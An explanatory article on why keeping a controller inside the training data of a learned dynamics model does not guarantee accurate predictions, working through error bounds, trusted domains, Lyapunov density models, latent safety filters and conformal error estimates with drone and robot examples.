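# Why staying inside the training data does not guarantee accurate learned dynamics

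## Learned dynamics, data support and model accuracy

A learned dynamics model is a function, often a neural network, that predicts how a physical system will move next. Engineers fit it to recorded transitions, each consisting of the system's state at one moment, the control input applied, and the state that followed. Such models are useful when the physics is too complicated or too poorly known to write down in full. Controllers for robots, drones and other machines use them to plan.

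One example is the Crazyflie, a quadrotor that fits on a hand. In the flight recordings that *ASIA* (2026) uses as a benchmark, the drone's state is 12 measured numbers, its control input is the speeds of its four propellers, and samples are 10 milliseconds apart. *NanoBench* (2026), a data set for drones of the same class, uses a 12-number state with three numbers each for position, velocity, orientation and angular velocity. The model has to predict the state one step later from the current state and the four propeller speeds.

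The state is x and the control input is u. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) uses f for the true dynamics and g for the learned model. From state x with input u, the drone actually reaches the state f(x, u), and the model predicts g(x, u). The model error at x and u is the distance between these two states, ‖f(x, u) − g(x, u)‖. The true f is unknown, and engineers have only a finite list of its values, one for each recorded transition, usually with some measurement noise.

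To look further ahead than one step, a planner feeds the prediction back into g and predicts again. The *ASIA* benchmark does this for 50 steps, half a second of flight, without giving the model any of the true states in between. Early errors therefore affect the input to every later prediction. In closed-loop control, the controller also chooses each propeller speed from the state that the earlier speeds produced. A small difference between the predicted and the real state leads to a different command, which leads to a different next state, and the drone may reach a state that no recording covers. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) separates predictive accuracy from closed-loop guarantees because a good score on recorded flights does not establish that a controller is stable or safe.

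### Why a proof about the model needs an error bound

Suppose an engineer uses the learned model g to prove that the drone, under a certain controller, never comes closer than half a metre to a wall. Even if the proof is flawless, it applies only to g, while the real drone follows the true dynamics f. If the real drone drifts one centimetre per step further towards the wall than g predicts, and feedback does not correct the drift, the half-metre margin is gone after 50 steps.

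The missing ingredient is a number ε such that the model error is at most ε at every state and control input the system might reach. With that number in hand, the engineer can write the real system as

x(k+1) = g(x(k), u(k)) + w(k), with ‖w(k)‖ ≤ ε,

and prove safety for every possible sequence of disturbances w. Since the true model error is one of those sequences, the theorem now covers the drone. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, present this as one of two standard ways of bringing model error into the analysis, the other being a probabilistic description of the uncertainty.

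Ordinary model fitting does not supply ε. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, point out that engineers fit deterministic models to minimise an average prediction error, which does not bound how far the real system can deviate from the model. A property verified on the model carries over to the real system only if the analysis accounts for all these deviations. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) gives an exact condition for the transfer of safety properties: at every time step and in every test case, the set of outputs that the model can reach must contain the set that the real system can reach. Engineers can check this condition in the cases they have measured, but the measurements cannot prove that it holds in others.

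This is where closeness to the data enters. The safety argument that many designers have in mind runs roughly as follows:

1. The model is accurate inside the region that its training data cover.
2. The controller keeps the system inside that region.
3. Therefore the model is accurate wherever the system goes, and what holds for the model holds, within a small margin, for the system.

Keeping the system inside the training distribution is a hard control problem, because a step that stays within the distribution now can lead to a state from which every continuation leaves it. *Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for this problem. The paper acknowledges that being inside the training distribution does not necessarily guarantee that a learned model will be accurate, but adopts the condition because it is simple and widely used.

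### What "inside the data" means

At least five definitions of "inside the training data" are in use. Much of the work comparing them comes from chemistry and materials science, where regulators and researchers have long asked which substances a fitted model can be trusted for.

The crudest definition counts a query as inside the training data if each of its coordinates lies between the smallest and largest values of that variable in the training set, which makes the region a box. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) lists two defects of this definition: it ignores correlations between variables, and it cannot reveal empty regions. For example, if a drone flew fast only when tilted forward and hovered only when level, the box also contains fast flight while level, which is not in the training data.

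The convex hull is tighter. It is the smallest convex set that contains all the training points, which is also the set of all their weighted averages. It reflects some of the correlations between variables, but it also includes any holes in the data. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda, 2020) explains that when there are more variables than samples, a new point almost never falls inside the hull.

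A union of balls is more local, since a query counts as inside only if it lies within some radius r of a training point. Knuth and colleagues build their trusted domain, the region on which they assert a bound on model error, from such balls. The choices of r and of the distance measure both matter a great deal. A state mixes units such as metres and radians per second, so someone has to decide how to weight them against each other when measuring distance.

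Density-based definitions start from the probability distribution P that generated the data. Kang and colleagues count a state x and control input u as in-distribution when P(x, u) is at least a threshold c. In practice P is unknown, so engineers estimate it from the samples and then pick c.

The last definition, the mathematical one, says that the support of a probability distribution is the set of points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability. This definition has no threshold to tune, but it describes the distribution rather than the data set, so a region can lie in the support without containing any recorded samples. It can also be useless as a restriction. If an operator adds Gaussian noise to every propeller command, every combination of commands is in principle in the support, including those too improbable to occur in practice.

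These definitions disagree even on simple data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2024) mentions points on a circle, whose convex hull includes the empty middle. Suppose the data are a few hundred points around a circle of radius 1, with Gaussian scatter of 0.02 in each direction, and the two queries are the centre (0, 0) and the point (0.9, 0.9), which lies outside the circle near a corner of the box.

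| Definition | Centre (0, 0) | Corner (0.9, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each variable | inside | inside |
| Convex hull | inside | outside |
| Balls of radius 0.1 around samples | outside | outside |
| Density above a moderate threshold | outside | outside |
| Support of the sampling distribution | inside | inside |

No sample lies near either query. Schultz and colleagues conclude that a model's domain has no unique, universal definition, and instead define it by how reliable the model's predictions are. So a claim that a controller "stays within the training data" is incomplete until its author states the definition, the distance and the threshold.

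### Average error and worst-case error

"Accurate" can also refer to either average or worst-case error. Average error weights the model error at each state and control input by how often that pair occurs under the data distribution. Worst-case error is the largest model error anywhere in a region (mathematicians call accuracy in this sense uniform). A bound on worst-case error also bounds the average for any distribution confined to the region. A bound on average error does not limit the worst case in the same way, because a large error on a small enough part of the region barely changes the average.

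Training and testing normally measure a learned model's average error, but a safety proof requires a bound on its worst-case error. This is because a controller may steer the system into a region where the model is inaccurate and keep it there, even if that region rarely appears in the recorded data.

Guaranteeing a small worst-case error can take far more samples than guaranteeing a small average error. An unknown function can take any value between its samples unless something more is known about it. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) makes the strong assumptions that the function is a neural network of known architecture and that the samples are free of noise. Under these assumptions, the number of samples needed to guarantee a small average error grows only polynomially with the number of input variables, while the number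 needed to guarantee a small worst-case error grows exponentially with both the number of variables and the depth of the network. For 15 input variables, seven layers and coefficients no larger than 2, guaranteeing a worst-case error below about 0.001 would take more samples than there are atoms in the universe, however the sample points are chosen.

The Crazyflie model has 16 input variables, but learning it accurately may still be possible because the theorem concerns the hardest function in a very rich class. Functions in other classes can be much easier to learn. For example, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable if its degree is below m. Taking advantage of this requires knowledge about f from a source other than the samples.

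### A narrow bump between samples

A one-dimensional example is enough to break the link between support and accuracy in both directions. Let the state be a single number x, with no control input. An engineer records transitions from x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The true dynamics are

f(x) = 0.5x + 0.3 exp(−((x − 0.55)/0.01)²),

and the learned model is g(x) = 0.5x. The truth is a straight line with a narrow bump at 0.55, and the model has the line without the bump.

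The fit looks perfect at the training points. The samples nearest to the bump are 0.5 and 0.6, each five bump-widths from its centre, and the error there is 0.3 × exp(−25), or about 4 × 10⁻¹², which is too small for any real sensor to detect. At x = 0.55, the model predicts 0.275 but the true next state is 0.575, an error of 0.3. This point is within 0.06 of two training points and lies between the smallest and largest samples, so it is in the convex hull of the data. If the engineer drew starting states uniformly from the interval, 0.55 is also in the support of the sampling distribution, with the same density as every other point in the interval. The average error over the interval from 0 to 1 is only about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the worst case.

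At x = 3, twenty times the sample spacing beyond the last data point, both functions give 1.5 and differ by less than 10⁻²⁶⁰⁰⁰. Being inside the data's support is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for accuracy.

A safety proof for g can fail for the real system. Suppose the state must never exceed 0.56. Under g the state halves at every step, so a trajectory that starts at or below 0.56 never exceeds the limit. But the real system moves from 0.55 to 0.575 in one step, which breaks the limit. Its state never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, so a monitor that checks only whether the state has left the data range would raise no alarm.

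Shrinking the balls does not make the inference valid. A radius of 0.04 excludes the point 0.55, but it also excludes 0.25, where the model is nearly exact. A bump ten times narrower, centred at 0.51, would lie inside the smaller balls and be just as undetectable from the data.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*. They consider a planned sequence of control inputs that passes through a state and input with no sample nearby. Adding a smooth bump of height a to the dynamics there, or subtracting it, gives two systems that produce exactly the same records. Their next states from that point differ by 2a, and nothing in the data limits a. A method guaranteed to be correct for every system consistent with the records must therefore either decline to certify the plan or return a set of possible states of infinite width.

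Runtime monitors, components that reject a model's output when it looks untrustworthy, can fail in the same two ways. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which is mainly about image classifiers, distinguishes the training distribution from what it calls the model's scope, the set of inputs on which the model is correct. A monitor that checks whether inputs come from the training distribution will reject good predictions outside it and, more dangerously, accept bad ones inside it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) adds the range of conditions for which engineers designed the system, which may differ from both. For learned dynamics, *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a measured mismatch with the training data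 may not correspond to prediction error.

Distance from the data still matters. Barbiero and colleagues grant that a point just outside the hull may be easier to predict than one in a sparse part of its interior, but they still expect points outside to be harder in most practical cases. Judging by the records alone, the success at x = 3 was luck, because eleven samples between 0 and 1 gave the engineer no reason to trust the model there.

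Dismissing the bump as contrived requires a belief about f that the eleven samples do not contain, even if real drones do not behave this way. There are three views on where such a belief should come from. One is that a model can be trusted near its training data, provided that its error cannot change too quickly from one point to the next. Another is that trust should depend on measured error, whatever the distance to the nearest training point. The third is that trust should rest on known physical structure, which can constrain a model's predictions even where nobody has collected data.

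## The case for staying close to the data

How far from its training data a model can be trusted depends on how fast its error can change from one point to the next. In 2020, Knuth and colleagues proved a theorem based on this condition and used it to build a planner.

### Deriving the bound

Let z stand for a state and control input taken together, so that the model error at z is ‖f(z) − g(z)‖. Let z̄ be a training point. The engineer can compute the error there, because the record contains f(z̄) and the model supplies g(z̄). Adding and subtracting the difference at z̄ changes nothing:

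f(z) − g(z) = [(f(z) − g(z)) − (f(z̄) − g(z̄))] + [f(z̄) − g(z̄)].

By the triangle inequality, the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. The second bracket is just the training error at z̄. The first is the amount by which f − g changes between z̄ and z, and if L is a Lipschitz constant of f − g, that change is at most L times the distance between the two points. Hence

‖f(z) − g(z)‖ ≤ L‖z − z̄‖ + ‖f(z̄) − g(z̄)‖.

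To cover a whole region D, take the worst case of each term. The fill distance b is the largest distance from any point of D to its nearest training point, and e is the largest training error in D. Everywhere in D, then, the model error is at most

ε = L·b + e.

This is the worst-case number that a safety proof needs. The constant L applies to the difference f − g, so f can change arbitrarily fast, provided that g changes in nearly the same way.

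Knuth and colleagues illustrate the bound with a one-dimensional system without control inputs. The true dynamics are curved, and the learned model is a straight line over the region from −1 to 2. The Lipschitz constant of the error is 0.1919, the fill distance is 0.3633 and the largest training error is 0.1161. The bound is 0.1919 × 0.3633 + 0.1161, or about 0.186. The gaps between samples contribute about 0.07 of this, and the rest is training error. Adding samples to fill the gaps could therefore not bring the bound below 0.116 if the straight line stayed the same.

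The theorem also holds for the narrow bump from the background section, where f − g is a spike of height 0.3 halfway between two samples. The steepest slope of that spike is about 25.7, and no point of the interval is more than 0.05 from a sample, so the bound is about 1.29. This is far too loose to be useful, but it is correct, and it would stop an engineer from trusting the model. Reducing L·b to 0.01 would take about 1,300 evenly spaced samples, which would reveal the bump anyway. The engineer also has to know L, and estimating it from the slopes between the original eleven samples would give almost zero.

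### Building a trusted domain

Covering a large box with samples quickly becomes impractical as variables are added. Halving the fill distance in d dimensions takes roughly 2^d times as many samples, or about 65,000 times as many for the 16 variables of the Crazyflie model. Knuth and colleagues avoid this by fitting the region to the data. Their trusted domain D consists of balls of radius r around training points, so b cannot exceed r.

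The method first discards training points where the model's error is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean. It places balls only around the remaining points, so even here closeness to the data is not the only test.

Choosing r involves a loop. A larger radius gives the planner more room, but it also increases the fill distance and may bring in places where the error changes faster. The algorithm starts with a small radius, estimates L on the resulting region and computes ε. If ε is smaller than r, it stops. Otherwise it enlarges r to slightly more than ε and tries again. Since ε is at most L·r + e, any radius with

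r > e / (1 − L)

will do, as long as L is below 1. With L = 0.5 and e = 0.1, for example, r must exceed 0.2. If L reaches 1, the guaranteed error can grow as fast as the balls do, and the algorithm gives up.

The condition ε < r lets the planner keep the real system inside D. Suppose the planned state and control input lie within r − ε of some training point. The real state differs from the planned one by at most ε, so it is still within r of that point. The planner therefore needs only one nearby training point to certify the step.

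That argument covers a single step. To stop errors from accumulating along a plan, the planner also checks that a feedback correction exists at each step. From any state within ε of the plan, some admissible control input must take the model exactly to the next planned state. The real system then lands within ε of that state, where another correction is available, so its trajectory stays within ε of the plan throughout. This requirement is restrictive because the system needs at least as many control inputs as state variables. A robot arm with directly commanded joint velocities meets it, but a Crazyflie, with four propellers and 12 state variables, does not.

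### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

Everything so far depends on L, which nobody can compute directly because f is unknown. An engineer can sample pairs of points, and for each pair divide the change in f − g by the distance between the points. Every such slope is a lower bound on L, however, and a safety proof needs an upper bound. Knuth and colleagues bridge the gap with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the maxima of large samples:

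1. Draw a batch of random pairs from D and keep the steepest slope.
2. Repeat this for many batches, which gives a list of maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the list. Distributions of this family have a finite upper limit, and the fitted limit serves as the estimate of L.
4. Test the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether data are compatible with a distribution, and add a margin based on the standard error of the fit.

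The size of the margin depends on ρ, the probability the user chooses for the final figure exceeding the true L. The planner needs three such constants, one for f − g and two for parts of the learned model, so its overall guarantee holds with probability ρ³. The experiments used ρ = 0.975, which gives an overall probability of about 0.93. If the three estimates are valid, the guarantee covers all plans for all time, whereas many probabilistic guarantees cover one trajectory or episode at a time.

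But the probability ρ holds only asymptotically, as Knuth and colleagues acknowledge. The theorem behind step 3 describes the distribution of maxima as the number of pairs per batch tends to infinity, and does not specify how many pairs are enough for a particular f. Passing a goodness-of-fit test means only that the maxima collected so far are not clearly inconsistent with the fitted curve. In the two-dimensional experiment below, the fitted limit was 0.117 and the added margin was less than 0.001, which allows for scatter in the fit but not for a steep part of f that no pair straddled.

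There are other ways to obtain L. *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) models the unknown dynamics as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the same fit that bounds the size of the model error also bounds its slope. Instead of relying on the steepest sampled pair, this method relies on a prior assumption about how smooth f is, which the engineer expresses by choosing the covariance function.

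### The first experiments

Knuth and colleagues tested the planner in simulation. The simplest system had two state variables and two control inputs, with 9,000 training points from one part of the state space and 1,000 further samples for estimating L. The bound on tracking error was 0.215. Over 70 random pairs of start and goal, the largest closed-loop tracking error was 0.199, just inside the bound, and the largest error in each run averaged 0.099. A planner without the checks averaged 8.7, with a worst case of 15.2, even though each of its runs was scored on the better result from two learned models.

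The second system was a simplified quadrotor with six state variables and six control inputs. Nine million training points near hover and a million further samples gave an error bound of 0.134. The worst closed-loop error in 100 runs was 0.008, so the bound was very loose. The rival planner's mean error was 10.6. In a course with obstacles, 500 plans from the trusted-domain planner produced no collisions. The bound was much tighter for a simulated seven-joint arm, where the worst error over 20 plans around a table was 0.107 against a bound of 0.111.

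These results show that the bound held and that the planner that ignored it failed badly. They do not show how much of the benefit came from staying near the data, because the rival planner also skipped the check for a feedback correction. Feedback clearly mattered, since a plan that stays close to the data is little use if the real system drifts away from the plan. When Knuth and colleagues executed the two-dimensional trusted-domain plans without feedback, the mean error rose from 0.099 to 12.8, worse than the rival's 10.4 without feedback.

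### A bound for each location

A single ε for the whole region wastes information, since it charges the planner for the largest gap and the worst training error wherever it goes. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, apply the triangle inequality to every training point and keep the best result:

model error at z ≤ the minimum over i of { L‖z − zᵢ‖ + eᵢ },

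where eᵢ is the training error at point zᵢ. The most useful point need not be the nearest one. With L = 0.2, a neighbour at distance 0.05 with training error 0.10 gives a bound of 0.11, but a point six times as far away with training error 0.01 gives 0.07.

The method also no longer requires one control input per state variable. It learns a controller that makes neighbouring trajectories of the model converge at a known rate. It then uses that rate and the local error bound to compute an error tube around each candidate plan. The planner accepts a plan only if the whole tube stays inside the trusted domain and clear of obstacles. A large L both raises the error bound and slows the guaranteed convergence.

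The comparisons in this work separate the effect of keeping the plan in the trusted domain from the effect of the error bound the planner assumes. The earlier experiments had mixed the two. The simulated test systems were a car with four state variables, a planar quadrotor with six state variables but only two inputs, and a rope with 22 state variables that the robot dragged by one end. The table shows in how many trials the real trajectory left the tube that was supposedly guaranteed to contain it.

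| Assumed error bound | Plan stays in trusted domain | Car (50 trials) | Quadrotor (65) | Rope (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location-dependent bound | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean training error | yes | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error | yes | 0, but no plan in 19 | no plan in any trial | 6 |
| Largest training error | no | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Location-dependent bound | no | 43 | 65 | 9 |

The last two rows support the case for staying close to the data. Even the location-dependent formula fails outside the trusted domain, because the engineers estimated L only inside it. But the second and third rows show that staying inside the trusted domain is not enough. Those plans did so, but the planner assumed that errors between training points are no worse than errors at them. On the rope, this assumption failed in all ten trials for the mean and in six of ten for the maximum. The first row avoided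 this problem because its formula includes the term L‖z − zᵢ‖, which allows for error growing between samples.

### Staying near the data for good

The obvious way to stay near the data is to reject, at each step, any state-action pair whose density is too low. Kang and colleagues constructed an example in which this rule fails even though the planner knows the dynamics and the data distribution perfectly.

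Take a version of it with a planner that looks three steps ahead. The state is a whole number, the action is a whole number that gets added to it, and the reward equals the action, so the planner prefers to move right. The system starts at 0. The data distribution has eight equal shares:

- Three shares are steps of −1 from the states 0, −1 and −2, and a fourth is staying put at −3.
- Three more are steps of +1 from 0, 1 and 2.
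- The last share is spread evenly over 100 different actions at state 3.

Suppose every state and action must have a probability of at least 1/8. Three steps to the right satisfy the rule and earn the most reward, so the system moves to 1. From there the data contain only further steps to the right. At state 3, every action has a probability of at most 1/800, and the data contain no way back. Moving left would have earned less, but the system could then have stayed at −3 forever, at probability 1/8. Planning further ahead would reveal this trap, but the same construction can place a trap just beyond any fixed horizon.

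A Lyapunov density model is a function G that scores a state and action by the worst density that the system will have to accept later, assuming that it chooses its later actions as well as possible. With P for the density of the data,

G(x, u) = the minimum, over all future action sequences, of the largest value of −log P along the trajectory.

In the example, stepping right from 0 scores log 800, about 6.7, and stepping left scores log 8, about 2.1. A limit of log 8 on G therefore rules out the first step towards the trap. The general proof needs only two properties of G. First, G is never smaller than −log P, so a low score means the current density is high enough. Second, from any state and action, some next action leads to a score no higher than the current one, so a system that starts within the limit can stay within it indefinitely. The name comes from Lyapunov functions, which control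 theorists use in the same way to show that a system can remain near an equilibrium.

The room such a limit leaves depends on how the data were collected. Kang and colleagues computed G for a two-dimensional system that spirals outwards if left alone. When the recorded actions were random and centred on zero, G excluded most of the dense region because the system could not be kept inside it from those states, and only a small area around the origin remained. When a stabilising controller had collected the data, most of the dense region remained.

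In practice, engineers know neither P nor f and must learn G from the same transitions as the model, so errors in the learned G carry over to the guarantee. Kang and colleagues used learned versions of G to restrict short-horizon planners on three simulated tasks: a one-legged hopping robot, a lunar lander and insulin control for a diabetic patient. With the best threshold for each method, planners restricted by G earned more reward than those restricted by density alone or by disagreement among several models. On the hopping task, a loose threshold let the planner exploit errors in the model, and the robot fell over. The robot hopped to its target with a medium threshold, but with the strictest one it stayed within the training distribution by standing still and made no progress toward the target.

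G guarantees density, but linking density to accurate predictions takes a further assumption. To bound the difference between the reward a planner expects and the reward it receives, Kang and colleagues assume that model error affects the reward by at most a constant divided by √P(x, u). This is plausible as a rule of thumb, since denser regions contain more samples and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of their number. But it is an assumption about f and g, and the density is not enough to confirm it. In the bump example, the density is uniform, so the assumption allows the same error everywhere, and the constant would have to be large enough to cover the error at the bump. An engineer cannot determine that constant from P. The paper itself concedes that being in-distribution does not ensure accuracy.

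### From density to uncertainty

The work described so far assumed the controller receives the state as a short list of numbers, but more recent systems often start from camera images. A network called a world model compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers with no fixed physical meaning, and predicts how that list will change under each action. A latent safety filter uses these predictions to check whether a proposed action could lead to failure and, if so, substitutes a safer one.

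Such a filter inherits the world model's mistakes. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a certain forbidden area. When the model predicted the outcome of driving in, its image showed the car suddenly in a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relied on this prediction would have classified the manoeuvre as safe.

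The UNISafe method treats an unfamiliar transition as a failure in its own right. An ensemble of networks predicts the next latent state, and strong disagreement among them marks the transition as out-of-distribution. The filter then computes the states from which the robot can avoid both the known failures and the unfamiliar transitions. This is the same long-term reasoning as in a Lyapunov density model, but it uses disagreement instead of density.

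The experiments also show that how engineers measure familiarity matters. In the car task, a filter based on the density of latent states alone recognised only 56% of the unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87%, and ensemble disagreement reached 95%. The latent state alone is a poor measure of familiarity because the world model tends to map unfamiliar situations onto familiar-looking latent states, so a wrong prediction can look like training data.

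On a harder task, a simulated arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the unfiltered controller failed in 41% of runs, a latent filter without the uncertainty signal in 30%, and UNISafe in 20%. The share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%. UNISafe also worked on a real arm playing Jenga.

UNISafe sets its disagreement threshold by conformal prediction, which uses scores from held-out data to choose a limit that new data of the same kind will exceed only with a small, chosen probability. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms, so the filter will rarely call a transition unfamiliar on a trajectory like those in the training data. It does not limit how often the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues accept that a transition can count as in-distribution and still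 be predicted incorrectly.

A year later, *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) showed this mistake in an experiment. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's disagreement score was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The ensemble members had all learned from the same trajectories, and they all predicted the old speed.

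In a second task, an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the world model with delayed images or a changed time step, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the filters they tested, but it also raised so many alarms that the arm often stalled. The signal it relies on had given too few warnings in the first task and gave too many in this one. Their own filter drops that signal and judges the model by its recent accuracy instead, widening the safety margin whenever recent predictions have disagreed with what the cameras then showed.

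Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure unnecessary caution in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe transitions that share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe transitions to reject every recorded unsafe one. The share depends on what the encoder, the part of the network that compresses the image, keeps and discards. In a visual navigation task, an encoder trained separately on safety labels had the smallest share, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions. These unavoidable refusals are a counterpart to the standing hopper example, and no choice of threshold can remove them without accepting recorded unsafe transitions.

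Other successors keep the trusted domain but change how engineers obtain its error bound. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the one-step error of a latent world model, and requires the whole tube of reachable latent states to stay inside a calibrated in-domain region. *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026) filters an agent's imagined trajectories with a Lyapunov density model learned from recorded data. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) instead applies conformal calibration to robust control outside the training distribution. Glen Chou also co-wrote the 2020 and 2021 trusted-domain papers.

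### The premises that do the work

In the bound L·b + e, closeness to the data controls only b.

The guarantee depends most on having a valid L, which the samples alone cannot determine. If the true constant in the one-dimensional example were 0.5 instead of 0.1919, the guaranteed error would rise from 0.186 to 0.298 without any change in the samples or the region. A planner using the old figure would stay as close to the data as before, but its guarantee would no longer hold.

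Small training error is easier to check, because the records contain the answers. The relevant measure is the maximum error over the region, not the mean. If e is larger than the safety margin, staying close to the data does not help, because the model is not accurate enough even at the recorded points.

The remaining premises are that the dynamics are deterministic and the state is complete. Together they make f a function, so the same state and control input always lead to the same next state. Knuth and colleagues note that random dynamics can break their estimate of L. If two records have the same state and input but different next states, the slope between them has zero in its denominator, and no finite L exists. Chou and colleagues likewise assume noise-free training data.

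An incomplete state has the same effect, even without randomness. Suppose a drone's thrust weakens as its battery drains, but the model's inputs don't include the battery's charge. If the drone returns to a recorded state and receives the same command, its distance from the training data is zero, yet it can end up somewhere different from before.

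## The case for measuring error instead of distance from the data

Comparing the drone's predicted state with the state it actually reached would have revealed the effect of its draining battery, which no measure of distance could have done. The second view is therefore that a model deserves trust at a state and control input if there is evidence that its error there is small.

Engineers can measure a learned model's error at a point only after the system has been there, but a controller has to choose its input beforehand. Any method based on measured error therefore needs an assumption to infer the error at new points from errors measured elsewhere.

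### From residuals to error estimates

A residual is the difference between a recorded next state and the model's prediction of it. Training makes the residuals on the training transitions small, so engineers hold back some transitions and measure the error on those.

The engineer can use held-out residuals to find the narrow bump from the background section. Suppose the engineer records 100 extra transitions from random starting points between 0 and 1 and keeps them out of training. The model error exceeds 0.01 on about 3.7% of the interval, so there is about a 98% chance that at least one of the 100 will reveal it. This test does not require a Lipschitz constant. If the bump were ten times narrower, the chance would fall to about 31%.

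If n independent held-out transitions all have errors below ε, then with 95% confidence, transitions with larger errors make up at most about 3/n of the data distribution. A thousand such transitions limit that share to about 0.3%, but they do not show where the larger errors occur or how large they are. The bound assumes independence, and Crazyflie samples taken 10 milliseconds apart are almost duplicates, so it is safer to hold out whole flights than scattered samples.

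A controller also needs an estimate for each point, and ensembles are the usual way to get one. An ensemble is several models trained separately on the same records, from different random starting weights and often on different random resamples of the data. Where the data determine the answer, the models should agree, and elsewhere they are free to differ. Each of the N models usually predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². For one state variable at a point z, with μ̄ as the average of the means, the total variance is

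σ²(z) = (1/N) Σ σᵢ²(z) + (1/N) Σ (μᵢ(z) − μ̄(z))².

The first term is the models' estimate of the noise in the system itself (aleatoric uncertainty). The second is the disagreement among the models, which reflects what the data do not determine (epistemic uncertainty) and should shrink with more data.

A Gaussian process gives a variance directly. If k is its covariance function, K the matrix of covariances between the training points, k_z the vector of covariances between z and those points, and τ² the noise variance, then

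σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k_zᵀ (K + τ²I)⁻¹ k_z.

Once the engineer has fixed the covariance function and the noise level, the variance in this formula depends only on where the samples lie, not on the recorded next states, so it is a measure of distance. With a single noise-free sample at distance d and the common squared-exponential covariance, the standard deviation is s√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)), where s is its value far from all data and ℓ is a length scale. At a distance of 0.05, this is 5% of s if ℓ is 1, but almost equal to s if ℓ is 0.01. The eleven samples in the bump example lie on a straight line, so fitting ℓ to them would favour the larger value and give a small variance at the bump.

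In *Robust Regression for Safe Exploration in Control*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2019) found these parameters hard to tune in simulated pendulum and drone-landing tasks, especially when the model had several outputs.

### The conformal threshold

Neither ensemble disagreement nor Gaussian process variance guarantees anything about the true error unless further assumptions hold. Conformal prediction obtains a guarantee from held-out residuals alone and works with any model:

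1. Set aside n calibration transitions that played no part in training, and compute the model error e₁, …, eₙ on each.
2. Choose a miss rate α, such as 0.1.
3. Sort the errors and let the threshold q be the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

The error on a new transition then satisfies

P(eₙ₊₁ ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α,

provided that the new transition is exchangeable with the calibration transitions. This means that reordering all n + 1 of them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition. The proof is short. Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, so the probability that it is among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

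With 99 calibration transitions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest error. With α = 0.005, it would be the 100th smallest. But 99 transitions give only 99 errors, too few to support such a strong claim, so the threshold is infinite.

The probability in this guarantee is an average over both the calibration set and the new transition, so at a particular state the error may exceed q with probability greater than α. Engineers can make the bound vary from point to point by dividing each calibration error by the ensemble's σ at that point and computing q from these ratios. The bound at z is then q·σ(z), which is tighter where the models agree, but the guarantee is still an average.

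### Separating error from distance

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball et al., 2021) tested whether uncertainty scores follow a model's error or its distance from the data. Offline model-based reinforcement learning trains a controller inside a dynamics model learned from a fixed set of recordings. If the model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, training will steer the controller there. Methods such as MOPO counter this by subtracting a penalty from the reward where the model is uncertain. In theory, the penalty should reflect the distance between the true dynamics f and the learned dynamics g, which for a deterministic system reduces to the model error ‖f − g‖. In practice, f is unknown, so these methods use an uncertainty score computed from an ensemble of models.

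The experiment used two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, with recordings that ranged from random to expert behaviour. For each data set, Lu and colleagues trained an ensemble of seven networks as the model, then trained several controllers inside it without any penalty. They kept the five controllers whose reward the model overestimated most. These had learned to exploit the model's mistakes, so they are a hard test for any uncertainty score.

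They generated trajectories with these controllers in the learned model. They then set the true simulator to each generated state, applied the same action, and compared the next state with the model's prediction. They also computed the distance from each state and action to the nearest training point, so every generated point had an uncertainty score, a true error and a distance. Because the simulator was reset to a generated state at each step, these one-step errors exclude drift from earlier steps.

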